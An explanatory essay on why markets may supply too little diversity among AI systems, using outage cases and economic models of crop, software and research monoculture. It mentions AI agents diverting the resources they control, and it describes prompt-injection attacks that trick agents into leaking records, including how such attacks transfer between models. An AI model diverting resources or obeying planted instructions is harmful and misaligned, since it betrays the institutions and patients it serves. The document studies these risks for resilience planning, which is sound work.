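# Diversity among AI systems as an underprovided public good

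## What does it mean to call diversity among AI systems a public good?

Many institutions now hand whole tasks to AI systems, and a few companies supply the strongest systems. A *fallback* is an AI system that can take over a task when the main system fails or its supplier withdraws it. *Fallback diversity* is the availability of fallbacks that are unlikely to fail at the same time as the main system and for the same reason. It benefits the institution that arranges it, as well as everyone else who would suffer if many institutions stopped working at once. Those who call fallback diversity an underprovided public good mean that the market supplies too little of it because nobody pays buyers or developers for this wider benefit.

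### When the usual system goes away

Suppose a hospital relies on AI to read its mammograms. Its radiologists read fewer scans, some leave, and the new ones train with the system always on. If the system then goes down, the hospital has to fall back on its radiologists, who may no longer be able to do the work.

The evidence that people lose skill by relying on AI is suggestive so far. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a dozen fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for three final problems. The assisted group solved 57% of these, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The way the researchers screened out weak participants may have inflated that gap. When they repeated the experiment with a pretest, the gap shrank to 71% against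 77%, and the loss was mainly among people who had asked the assistant for answers outright. Working on fractions for a quarter of an hour is also very different from practicing radiology for a career. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a closer case, in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began to use AI routinely. That study had no randomized control group, only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the period could explain the drop. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise cautions that the recent experiments do not by themselves establish durable skill loss.

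But clinics would need a fallback even if the stronger finding were wrong. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez also covers, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. If a clinic reduced its staff to match and the system then went down, the remaining radiologists would have nearly 80% more reading to do, however skilled they were.

Suppliers can also withdraw a system with almost no notice. On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. Fortune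 (2026) reported that access returned at the end of June, after the government relaxed the controls.

### Why a second system may not help

In June, Anthropic's customers could still use the company's other models. An older Claude model can stand in for a newer one that becomes unavailable, but it wouldn't help against a measure aimed at Anthropic itself, such as the Pentagon's declaration a few months earlier that the whole company was a supply-chain risk (Carrier Management, 2026).

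A rival company's model would cover that case, but rival companies may run their models in the same data center. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all suffered outages on the same morning. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in about half an hour, and Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic had agreed in May to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a SpaceX data center in Memphis, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Public information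 did not confirm a common cause, and OpenAI's explanation is evidence against one. Still, a firm that had chosen Claude as its backup for Grok could have lost access to both that morning, and it could not have told from the brand names that the two might share infrastructure.

Models that run in different buildings can still share faults. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis" of Bommasani and colleagues, which holds that decision systems built on the same foundation model (a large general model that others adapt) or the same training data tend to exclude the same people. By the same logic, if the hospital's main system misses a rare tumor because its training data held few examples, a second system trained on the same data will probably miss it too, even if it runs on another continent.

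The correlation of failure, written ρ, measures how strongly the failures of two systems are linked. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Suppose a hospital has two systems, each down one day in a hundred. Both are down on one day in 10,000 if ρ is 0, but on one day in a hundred if ρ is 1, in which case the second system gives the hospital no extra protection. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between, and we can only find ρ for a given pair by measuring it.

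*Monoculture* is the state in which most users depend on one model, or on models that fail together. A market with five competing suppliers is a monoculture if an outage at one data center would take down all five. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use the term more narrowly to mean that a single algorithm makes all decisions of a certain type, and they call the opposite "polyculture". They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Much of their discussion concerns decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, where critics fear that one algorithm will reject the same applicant everywhere. Losing a service is a different harm, but their warning against quick analogies with farming still applies, because a blight that destroys a whole field of identical plants doesn't prove anything about software.

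### Active diversity and the standby reserve

A society can have fallback diversity in two forms. Under *active diversity*, different institutions use different models in normal times. With a *standby reserve*, everyone may use the best model, but someone keeps an independent model tested, supplied with computing power and ready to use.

Suppose ten hospitals can use two AI systems that fail independently, each down one day in a hundred. If all ten hospitals use the same system and have no backup, they all lose service together one day in a hundred. If five use each system, still with no backup, each hospital loses service just as often, but five hospitals are down on about one day in fifty and all ten on only one day in 10,000. If all ten use one system and can switch instantly to the other, each hospital loses service on only one day in 10,000.

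Splitting the hospitals therefore helps, by itself, only if ten closures at once do more than twice the damage of five. They probably would, because ambulances can drive to the next emergency department when one shuts for a morning, but have nowhere to go when all of them shut. This extra damage is the *systemic loss*, the harm to society when many institutions fail at once, beyond the sum of what each would lose if it failed alone. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe a partly similar week in November 2026. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down worldwide, in part because of a failed server upgrade, and a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. The reported causes were ordinary technical faults and the US government saw no link between the incidents, so they are evidence about shared services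 in general more than about AI models.

The standby reserve looks far better in the hospital calculation partly because that calculation leaves out the difficulties of maintaining one. Somebody has to pay for machines that mostly sit idle, somebody has to keep testing a model that nobody uses daily, and the hospitals have to practice switching to it. Active diversity avoids much of this, since daily use exposes a model's faults. But it requires some institutions to work all year with something other than the best model and bear a *capability gap*, the value a user gives up by using an alternative. The two forms can also be combined. A model that five hospitals use every day can be the reserve for the other five if its supplier can handle double the load.

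A loss of variety in what models write is a serious concern, but it has little to do with whether models can serve as fallbacks for each other. *Culture in the Code* (2026) uses "monoculture" for the dominance of one way of knowing over others, with a loss of linguistic variety, and borrows the philosopher Yuk Hui's word "technodiversity" for what disappears. Two models can write in quite different voices yet run on the same machines, so that one outage stops both. Models that read scans identically and correctly are excellent fallbacks for each other, as long as they don't fail or make mistakes at the same time.

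### How far the label "public good" fits

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if a supplier can keep people from using it. Under the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a public good is neither. National defense is the usual example, since protecting one resident doesn't reduce the protection of others. Food, which is both, is a typical private good. Fish stocks are rival but hard to exclude people from, which makes them a common-pool resource. A good that is excludable but not rival is a club good; Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give satellite networks as an example in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Some economists define public goods mainly by non-rivalry. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, for example,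 calls a club good an "excludable public good".

Diversity among AI systems comes out differently depending on which part of it one looks at.

| What diversity provides | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower risk of general breakdown | No | No | Public |
| Published findings on which systems fail together | No | No | Public |
| A firm's own backup contract | Yes | Yes | Private |
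| A shared reserve on an ordinary day | Hardly | Yes | Club |
| The same reserve in a general outage | Yes | Yes, unless it is open to all | Private, or common-pool if open to all |

The lower risk of general breakdown fits the definition of a public good well. If independent fallbacks keep a country's hospitals and payment systems running, a resident who paid nothing toward them benefits as much as one who did, and neither resident's benefit reduces the other's. But the good may be public only within a particular area. Blomquist and colleagues note that goods can be public for a city, a country or a region as well as for the world, and fallbacks that serve one country's hospitals do little for patients elsewhere.

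A firm's contract with a second supplier is a private good. The supplier can refuse service, and nobody else can use the capacity the firm books. But the contract may benefit outsiders. If a second supplier keeps a bank running, for example, the bank's customers and the other banks waiting for its payments avoid disruption. Economists call such an effect an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses.

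The shared reserve is harder to classify. On an ordinary day, one more member takes almost nothing from the others. In a general outage, all the members need the reserve at once, and computing power that serves one hospital cannot serve another. A mild version of such a rush came in March 2026, when some users were urging others to cancel ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Carrier Management reported that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% since January and its paid subscribers had more than doubled since October. Claude's consumer apps then went down for part of a day, though businesses that had built Claude into their own systems kept their service throughout. Anthropic spoke of "unprecedented demand" but did not give it as the technical cause, so the episode gives only a limited indication of what a larger rush would do.

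The term "public good" is most accurate for the reduced risk alone, because the ingredients that produce it are mostly private or club goods. Blomquist and colleagues make the same division for AI safety as a whole, where the benefits are public but the computing power, money and specialists that produce them are rival and excludable. A government that wanted to supply the public good would have to buy a lot of rival capacity, enough to cover the worst day.

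### Best shots and weakest links

Public goods also differ in how individual contributions combine. For a *best-shot* good, one success is enough for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest a breakthrough in methods for proving software correct as an example. For a *weakest-link* good, the weakest contributor determines how well everyone is protected, as when a disease spreads from the one country that does not monitor for it.

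Keeping a service running is close to a best-shot good, because one working alternative is enough if the main system fails. The alternative also needs enough capacity, however, and each contributor's machines add to the total capacity. When a dangerous AI system can harm people other than its own users, for instance by helping criminals break into their computers, protection against it is a weakest-link good, because one such system is enough to do the harm.

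Adding independent systems makes it less likely that all of them fail at once, but more likely that at least one harms the public. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 1% chance of being down on a given day and a separate 1% chance of having a flaw that harms the public at large. Going from one system to three independent ones lowers the chance that all are down from 1% to one in a million, but raises the chance that at least one has the harmful flaw from 1% to almost 3%. When errors affect only a system's own users, spreading users over several systems means that fewer people suffer from any one error.

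### The claim in four premises

The full claim is that markets supply too little fallback diversity and that somebody should correct this. It rests on four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Independent systems reduce joint failure. For truly independent systems this is arithmetic, so the doubt is whether the systems on sale come close enough. The answer can differ by type of failure even for a single pair: separate data centers help against a power cut and do nothing about an error that both models learned from the same data.

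2. Much of the benefit goes to others. If a bank bears nearly all the damage from its own outages, it has reason enough to pay for its own backup, and the matter stays private however well the backup works.

3. Buyers and developers therefore provide too little. Blomquist and colleagues give the general reason in the case of safety, where a company pays the whole cost and captures only part of the benefit, and formal models of buyers' choices reach a similar result under certain conditions. But a benefit to outsiders does not guarantee a shortage. Rivalry between developers may produce alternatives anyway. A single large actor may also have so much at stake that it pays for the good regardless of what others do, a possibility that Blomquist and colleagues discuss for states under the name "privileged group".

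4. Closing the gap is worth its cost. A shortage can be real and still cheaper to live with than to cure, if the alternatives are much weaker than the best model or if the extra systems bring dangers of their own.

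## Why might each buyer's best choice leave everyone too dependent on one model?

Buyers can all end up depending on the same system even if each one chooses carefully. Economists have modeled how this can happen with crops, where a disease that takes hold in one field can spread to a neighbor's field planted with the same variety. Their models explain why buyers might provide too little diversity, but some of the assumptions fit AI systems badly.

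### Two farms and two crops

*Genetic Diversity and Interdependent Crop Choices in Agriculture* (Heal, Walker and colleagues, 2002) describes a game between two farmers who each plant one of two crops. A crop grown on only one farm suffers a serious infestation with probability p₁ if it is crop 1 and p₂ if it is crop 2. An infestation on one farm spreads to the other with probability q, but only if both grow the same crop. Both crops earn the same without an infestation and lose the same with one, so each farmer wants the lowest risk of infestation.

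A farmer whose neighbor also grows crop 1 can lose the harvest to an infestation that starts on the farmer's own land or, if none starts there, to one that starts next door and spreads. The total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₁q.

Suppose that crop 1 has a 10% risk of infestation, crop 2 has a 16% risk, and an infestation has a 50% chance of spreading between farms that grow the same crop. If both farmers plant crop 1, each faces a risk of 10% + (90% × 10% × 50%), or 14.5%. The table gives the risk for each combination, with farm 1's risk first.

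| | Farm 2 plants crop 1 | Farm 2 plants crop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Farm 1 plants crop 1 | 14.5%, 14.5% | 10%, 16% |
| Farm 1 plants crop 2 | 16%, 10% | 22.7%, 22.7% |

When both farmers grow crop 1, one who switches to crop 2 no longer risks catching the neighbor's infestations but has the weaker crop. The switcher's risk would rise from 14.5% to 16%, so neither farmer switches, even though a switch would cut the neighbor's risk from 14.5% to 10% and the pair's summed risk from 29% to 26%.

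In this game, the farmers choose too little diversity only when crop 2 is somewhat worse than crop 1, but not much worse. If crop 2's risk were below 14.5%, one farmer would plant it out of self-interest. If it were above 19%, the pair would do best with crop 1 on both farms, which is what they would plant anyway.

Two neighbors could also agree that one will pay the other to switch. Thousands of farmers would find such a deal much harder to reach. Heal and colleagues therefore suggest a "homogeneity tax", which would make seeds of the more popular varieties more expensive, or an equivalent subsidy for the less popular ones.

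### The same game with two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each use an AI agent to handle email and patient records, and each can build it on model A or model B. Instead of an infestation, they face an attacker who hides an instruction in a document to trick the agent into leaking records. If both hospitals use A, an attacker who has succeeded at one can try the same trick at the other, where it works half the time because the hospitals have different safeguards. With the same probabilities as before, both hospitals choose A, and each leaves the other more exposed than if they used different models.

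The comparison works for attacks, where one hospital's choice changes the other's risk, but not for ordinary outages. If the data center that runs A loses power, each hospital using A loses service whether or not the other uses it too. In such an outage, sharing a model does extra harm only through the systemic loss, for instance when ambulances have nowhere to go.

The assumption that trouble never spreads between different crops is also doubtful for AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents with hidden instructions. Attacks that beat the most robust model often worked on all the others, but attacks that beat weaker models seldom worked on the most robust one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, which found that models from the same provider tend to share weaknesses.

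If attacks spread even moderately between models, using different models can raise the hospitals' total risk. Suppose that an attack on one hospital carries over to the other 25% of the time when they use different models, compared with 50% when they use the same one. With one hospital on each model, the user of A faces a risk of 13.6% and the user of B a risk of 18.1%. These risks sum to 31.7%, compared with 29% if both hospitals used A. With these numbers, splitting lowers the total only if fewer than about 13% of attacks carry over from one model to the other.

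Buyers can have many AI models to choose from that still have much in common, as happened with crops. Heal and colleagues cite a 1993 study by the US National Research Council, which found that farmers in developed countries were planting more varieties of the major crops than in 1972. But the varieties shared much of their ancestry, so the genetic base was still shallow. The closest thing to shared ancestry in AI is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that students can inherit the stronger model's exploitable defects, and reports growing evidence of such shared weaknesses.

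### How a common crop breeds its own diseases

In the two-farm game, each crop has a fixed chance of an infestation starting on a given farm. Weitzman (2000) argued in *Economic Profitability Versus Ecological Entropy* that this chance depends on how much of the crop the world grows. Parasites specialize in particular hosts, and a widespread host gives them more opportunities to evolve. A farmer who plants another field of a common crop therefore makes new diseases slightly more likely for everyone who grows it, while bearing a negligible share of the expected losses.

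Larger islands hold more species, and Weitzman applied this pattern from ecology to farming by treating each crop as an island and its pathogens as the species. In his model, a crop grown on B fields worldwide has S = kBᶻ dangerous pathogens, where k and z are positive constants. For real islands, z is typically between 0.24 and 0.34, so the number of species grows more slowly than the area.

Each pathogen has a tiny probability ε of destroying any given field. A field survives all S pathogens with probability (1 − ε)ˢ, and the crop disappears only if all B fields die, which has probability [1 − (1 − ε)ˢ]ᴮ. A rare crop is vulnerable because only a few fields have to die. As farmers plant more of it, the chance of losing all of it at first drops to almost zero. But the number of pathogens grows too, and beyond some point they overwhelm the crop, however many fields there are.

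Weitzman then looked for the mix of crops that makes the loss of all of them least likely, for a given level of economic value. He proved that as ε approaches zero, this is the mix with the highest entropy the required value allows. If sᵢ is crop i's share of everything planted, entropy is

H = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

Ecologists had long used entropy to measure diversity, but the formula had no direct ecological meaning. Weitzman gave it one with a model in which entropy measures how well the whole system of crops resists collapse.

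With two crops and natural logarithms, H is 0 if one crop takes all the land and 0.69 if each takes half. Giving the second crop 1% of the land raises H from 0 to 0.056. Raising its share from 49% to 50% adds only 0.0002. The first small amount of an alternative is therefore worth far more than later additions.

The best mix for society maximizes Σ tᵢsᵢ + λH, where tᵢ is the profit from growing a little more of crop i, sᵢ is that crop's share of the land, H is the entropy of the shares, and λ is the weight society puts on security. Each crop's best share is proportional to e^(tᵢ/λ), so every crop gets some land, even one that loses money. If λ is close to zero, nearly all the land goes to the most profitable crop, and as λ grows the shares even out.

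Farmers left to themselves would ignore λH, so a government would have to tax or subsidize each crop by exactly tᵢ to bring them to the best mix. Weitzman called tᵢ a "monoculture tax" when positive and a "diversity subsidy" when negative. The taxes on two crops differ by λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their ideal shares, so if one crop should cover nine times as much land as another, its tax should be 2.2λ higher.

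His main practical conclusion was that keeping small amounts of many varieties is cheap insurance against catastrophe. He added that it makes little difference whether society plants an acre of a rare crop or stores the seed. Storing a copy of an AI model is a bit like storing seed. It costs little, but a hospital can't use the model until somebody supplies the machines to run it.

Weitzman's model assumes that failures are independent. He conceded that if one pathogen can attack several related crops, the entropy formula needs a more complicated replacement, though he expected the broad conclusion to survive. AI models that share training data are related in this way. Wide use also doesn't protect users of a hosted AI model, which runs on the supplier's machines. In Weitzman's model, a crop dies out only if every field dies separately, whereas a supplier can withdraw a hosted model from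 every customer at once.

Evidence from farming supports the direction of the externality better than its size. Antoine, Bourgeon and de Sousa (2025), in *Agricultural Productivity and Biodiversity Effects*, built on Weitzman's approach and studied 40 crops in 41,820 counties around the world. In a direct comparison that allowed for fixed differences between counties, greater crop diversity was associated with lower yields. But farmers may specialize in a crop because it already does well, so this comparison can mislead. To isolate the effect of diversity, they used the mix of crops that local soil and climate would favor. With this method, a 1% increase in diversity raised maize yields by about 6%, rice yields by 3.8% and wheat yields by 1.7%.

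These effects are suspiciously large. In the researchers' simulation, moving 1% of the leading crop's land to other crops raises that crop's total harvest by 8% on average, and more than doubles the maize harvest in counties where maize is the leading crop. They also cite a review of 52 studies that found an average economic gain of 0.75% from a 1% increase in crop diversity.

### From crops to computers

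Computer security experts brought the farming analogy into a public dispute about Microsoft. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the company's dominance endangered society because nearly all personal computers had the same flaws. Windows made up 94% of the operating systems and similar software sold to US consumers in 2002. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda had spread very quickly because each new machine they reached was likely to be running the same software as the last. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the report, but it said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

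Geer and colleagues pointed out that redundancy, such as a spare generator or a second copy of a database, protects against random faults but does little against an attack that spreads, because the spare has the same weakness as the original. They argued that society needs different kinds of system to protect against such attacks, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a critical industry or in government.

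Geer and colleagues blamed the monoculture on the supplier, which had tied its programs together so tightly that customers could hardly leave. In the economists' farm models, every farmer chooses freely, yet the result can still be too uniform. Making it easy to switch suppliers would remove the problem that Geer and colleagues described, but it would not by itself persuade a farmer to plant the riskier crop.

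Weitzman's argument applies to software only if popularity itself makes a system more likely to fail. In software, this can happen because attackers choose which systems to attack, rather than because germs breed. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce 2016) retells an example from O'Donnell in which Macs have 4% of the market, Windows has 85%, and 20% of attacks on Macs succeed. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible will target Windows unless it stops more than 99% of attacks.

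In Arce's own model, users can respond by choosing the other platform. At equilibrium, the ratio of the two platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. A platform with four times as many users as its rival must therefore be one-sixteenth as vulnerable to keep them. Users bear some of the risk that popularity brings, which discourages them from crowding onto one platform. But each newcomer also makes the platform a slightly better target, and almost all of that added risk falls on the other users.

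Recent figures are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. According to Surfshark's *92% of malware detections in 2026 were on Windows devices* (2026), Windows users were 66% of the active users of the company's antivirus program from January to July 2026 but had 92% of the detections, or about six times as many per user as on other devices. The figures come from one company's customers, don't separate the effect of popularity from that of weaker security, and include many attacks that failed.

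Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later had doubts about the monoculture analogy. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and antivirus programs. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of kinds of potato, while a company might manage two operating systems, which he considered little better than one. He also thought the analogy played down the cost of diversity. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) supports some of this caution for AI, since using more providers' models in its simulated financial markets did not remove the main cause of correlated failures.

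The customers of one AI supplier may have more in common than Schneier's computers did, because they can all be using the same model. They still give it different instructions and permissions, so an attack that succeeds at one firm may fail at another. A hosted model is also easier to repair than software that users must update themselves, because the supplier can change it for every customer at once. When Slammer struck, Microsoft had offered a fix for six months, but many users had not installed it.

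The analogy is reasonable for deliberate attacks on AI systems. An attacker gains more from a trick that works on the most common model, so a model's popularity can raise the danger for all its users. The developer of a popular model also earns more money to spend on defense, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger. The analogy fails for errors that a model learned from its training data, because a model that misses a rare tumor will miss it just as often whether one hospital uses it or a thousand do.

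Economists have begun to apply similar reasoning directly to AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that give AI agents control of real resources, some of which the agents may divert. Investors allow for their own exposure to such losses but take the probability of a loss as given, much as Weitzman's farmers do with disease. But the model is about how much AI capacity firms install, and mistakenly treating that probability as given need not lead them to choose too few kinds of AI.

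### Worse decisions without any failure

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared system can do harm even when it works as intended.

In one model, two companies each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each company can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but companies that both use the algorithm get the same ranking. The companies hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

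In the paper's illustration, a company that uses its recruiter hires candidate B, and one that uses the algorithm hires candidate A. If both use the algorithm, the first to choose gets A and the other gets C. Suppose A is worth 10 to an employer, B is worth 8 and C is worth 5. The two companies gain a total of 18 if only one uses the algorithm, and 15 if both do. The algorithm wrongly ranks C above B, but this does no harm when only one company uses it, because that company needs only the first name on the list.

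Both companies may choose the algorithm all the same. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The company that hires first does better with the more accurate ranking, so it prefers the algorithm.
2. The company that hires second may do better with its own recruiter. If its rival has just taken the algorithm's first choice, only the algorithm's second choice is left, and a fresh opinion may pick out someone better.
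3. Neither company knows in advance which will hire first. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the gain from using it when hiring first outweighs the loss when hiring second. Each company then uses it, whatever the other does.
4. Suppose the algorithm is only just accurate enough for that. Against a rival that uses the algorithm, a company then does hardly any better with it than with its recruiter. But a company with a recruiter does clearly better if its rival also relies on a recruiter, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both companies would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm.

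Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower. They proved that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm produces the paradox if two conditions hold. Roughly, the second company must benefit from an independent opinion and from having a less accurate rival.

The losses in their examples are small. With two companies, three candidates and one standard model of ranking errors, the companies' total gain is about 4% lower than if both had used recruiters. With three companies and four candidates, each company gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under another standard model of errors, the effect disappears, and if the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone is better off using it. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved that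 free choice always achieves at least half of the best possible total in a broad class of such games. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm could combine several independent estimates.

The result also depends on the companies competing for the same people. Two hospitals that use the same system to read mammograms are not competing for patients' scans, so neither gets worse results because the other uses it. The argument fits lenders choosing borrowers or traders looking for bargains better.

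Even without such competition, people can lose from uniformity if they value variety for its own sake. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who gain from adopting an AI system's style but also value sounding distinctive. In the model, each writer ignores what other writers gain from the contrast with that writer's style. As a result, any writer who conforms at all, and whose distinctiveness others value, conforms more than is best for the group.

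### One hundred institutions

Outages need their own example because neither the farm game nor the hiring game fits them well. Suppose 100 institutions all use model A, which is worth 100 a year to each. Model B is worth 97, so the capability gap is 3. Each model has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other, and no institution has a backup. If n institutions fail together, society loses n². It therefore loses 1 when one institution fails alone and 10,000 when all 100 fail together, which is as much as model A is worth to all of them in a year.

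If every institution uses A, the expected loss is 2% of 10,000, or 200 a year. If one institution moves to B, a failure of A stops only 99 institutions and costs 9,801. The expected loss falls to about 196.1 a year, including failures of B and the small chance that both models fail together. The move saves society about 3.9 a year and costs 3.

But the institution that moves gives up the whole 3 itself. If the loss from failures falls evenly on all 100 institutions, its own share of the saving is only about 0.04. All 100 face this same choice, so they all stay with A. Somebody would have to pay the first institution about 2.96 a year to cover the difference. Each further move saves less than the one before, so in this example only about a dozen institutions should move.

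A larger buyer would take more of the benefit into account, but perhaps still not enough. Suppose one company runs many of the institutions and bears half of society's loss when they fail. Moving one of them to B would still cost the company 3 and save it only about 1.9. Even the first move would pay for itself only if the company bore more than three-quarters of the total loss.

If attackers target more popular models more often, the gap between private and social benefit widens. Suppose a model's chance of failure is proportional to its share of users, and is 2% when all 100 use it. The first buyer to switch from A to B then saves society about 5.9 a year instead of 3.9, because the switch also makes A slightly less likely to fail. That buyer's share of the saving is still only about 0.06, though it would also be using a model that is attacked less.

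As with the ten hospitals earlier, splitting users between two models helps here only because joint failures do more damage than the same number of separate failures. If each failed institution cost society 100 regardless of how many others failed with it, moving one institution to model B would cost 3 and save nothing.

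## Do developers put too little into alternative systems?

If every developer works on the same kind of model, a hospital that wants a backup with different weaknesses may find none for sale. Economists have studied why inventors who expect that people will eventually need an alternative technology might still neglect it.

### A researcher with two technologies

Until the 2000s, nearly all research on vehicles went into gasoline engines, although many people expected other energy sources to have a large market later. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2012) asked whether markets systematically underinvest in such alternatives. A delay in developing them that looks harmful in hindsight doesn't prove that anyone invested too little at the time, so he used a model to study the question.

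His simplest example has two periods. In the first, a researcher divides one unit of time between today's technology, which gets a share x, and an alternative, which gets 1 − x. Today's technology improves with probability h(x) and the alternative with probability h(1 − x), and each extra bit of time raises these probabilities by less than the one before. An improvement multiplies a technology's quality by 1 + λ. The researcher can sell an improved version of today's technology at once, but nobody buys the alternative yet.

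In the second period, the world switches to the alternative with probability p. If it does, today's technology becomes worthless. Before any sales in that period, someone else improves on the researcher's result with probability v, in which case the researcher earns nothing more from it.

The researcher earns most by choosing x so that

h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x) p(1 − v)

Here h′ is the extra chance of success from a little more time. The left side is the gain from spending that time on today's technology. The 1 stands for first-period earnings, which follow immediately from success, and (1 − p)(1 − v) is the chance of earning again in the second period, which requires that the world does not switch and nobody overtakes the researcher. The right side is the gain from the alternative, which pays only if the world switches and nobody has overtaken the researcher by then.

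Economists compare this choice with that of an imaginary planner who wants the greatest total output, whoever earns the money. The planner's condition is

h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v) + (1 − p)v(1 + λ)] = h′(1 − x)[p(1 − v) + pv(1 + λ)]

Each side has one new term, for the case in which somebody else improves on the result. The researcher then loses the income, but society gets a product that builds on the first improvement and is better by a further factor of 1 + λ.

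Suppose that p and v are both one half, that each improvement doubles quality (λ = 1), and that the chance of success is the square root of the time spent. For the researcher, the bracket on the left is 1.25 and the factor on the right is 0.25. The planner adds 0.5 to each, giving 1.75 and 0.75. This raises the value of work on today's technology by 40% but triples the value of work on the alternative.

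If the chance of improving a technology is the square root of the share of time spent on it, the ratio of the two amounts of time is the square of the ratio of these values. The researcher therefore spends (0.25/1.25)², or 1/25, as much time on the alternative as on today's technology, which is 3.8% of the total. The planner's ratio is (0.75/1.75)², or 9/49, so the alternative gets 15.5% of the time. Under the planner's split, the chance of having an improved alternative when the switch comes is 39% instead of 20%, while the chance of improving today's technology falls from 98% to 92%.

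The gap depends heavily on how likely the researcher is to be overtaken. The table varies this probability and keeps the other numbers fixed. Its last column gives the share of the research's expected value that society loses if the researcher decides instead of the planner.

| Chance of being overtaken | Researcher's share for the alternative | Planner's share | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
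| 50% | 3.8% | 15.5% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 19.2% | 8% |

If nobody can overtake the researcher, the researcher and the planner make the same choice. The alternative still gets only a tenth of the time, because it may never come into use and can't earn anything in the first period. That is sensible given the odds, so a small share isn't by itself a sign of market failure. At 50%, the planner would quadruple the time spent on the alternative, but the loss is modest.

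### Where the shortage comes from

In the example, later inventors pay nothing to the researcher whose work they improve. Acemoglu considers this a fair simplification of real patent law, under which the inventor of something sufficiently new usually pays no royalties to earlier inventors, and patents expire after 20 years. Under a system that rewarded every contribution, today's laser makers would have to pay Einstein and Bohr. He also assumes that improvements build on each other. If later researchers could reach the same result without the first step, the planner would have less reason to pay for that step early.

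Acemoglu's full model has many products and researchers, and time runs continuously. When all researchers are alike, it has an equilibrium in which nobody works on alternatives at all. He proved that moving a few researchers to alternatives would then raise long-run growth if

α > η/(ζγ)

where α is the rate at which products switch to their alternatives and η is the rate at which a product improves when everyone works on current technologies. The alternative is ζ times as easy to improve and has a fraction γ of the current quality. Because Acemoglu assumes that ζγ is at most 1, switches have to come more often than improvements.

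This condition is hard to meet in AI. Nearly all leading language models still use versions of the Transformer, a 2017 design that developers have improved many times. If only growth matters, the full model therefore gives little support for moving AI researchers to alternatives. The two-period example doesn't need this condition because it assumes that the first hours spent on any technology are extremely productive, so some work on the alternative is always worthwhile.

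Acemoglu also suggests a partial remedy that needs no change in patents. Some researchers may choose to work on the alternative even when it pays less on average, because they are unusually good at it, unusually confident that the switch will come, or uninterested in doing what everyone else does. A profit-maximizing employer would want to move them back to current products, so society has a reason to maintain universities and independent laboratories.

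Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, built a simpler version of the model and found the same neglect of the alternative, but the opposite result for diversity. In his version the market divides research between the two technologies, while the planner puts all of it into the alternative, so correcting the neglect would reduce diversity. The planner does this to improve the next technology while it is easy to improve and have it ready when the switch comes. Suppose the alternative is twice as easy to improve, the switch to it comes once in ten years on average, the discount rate is 5% a year, and a product improves every two years when all research goes into current technologies. Under his formula, the alternative then gets 5% of research in the market and 100% under the planner.

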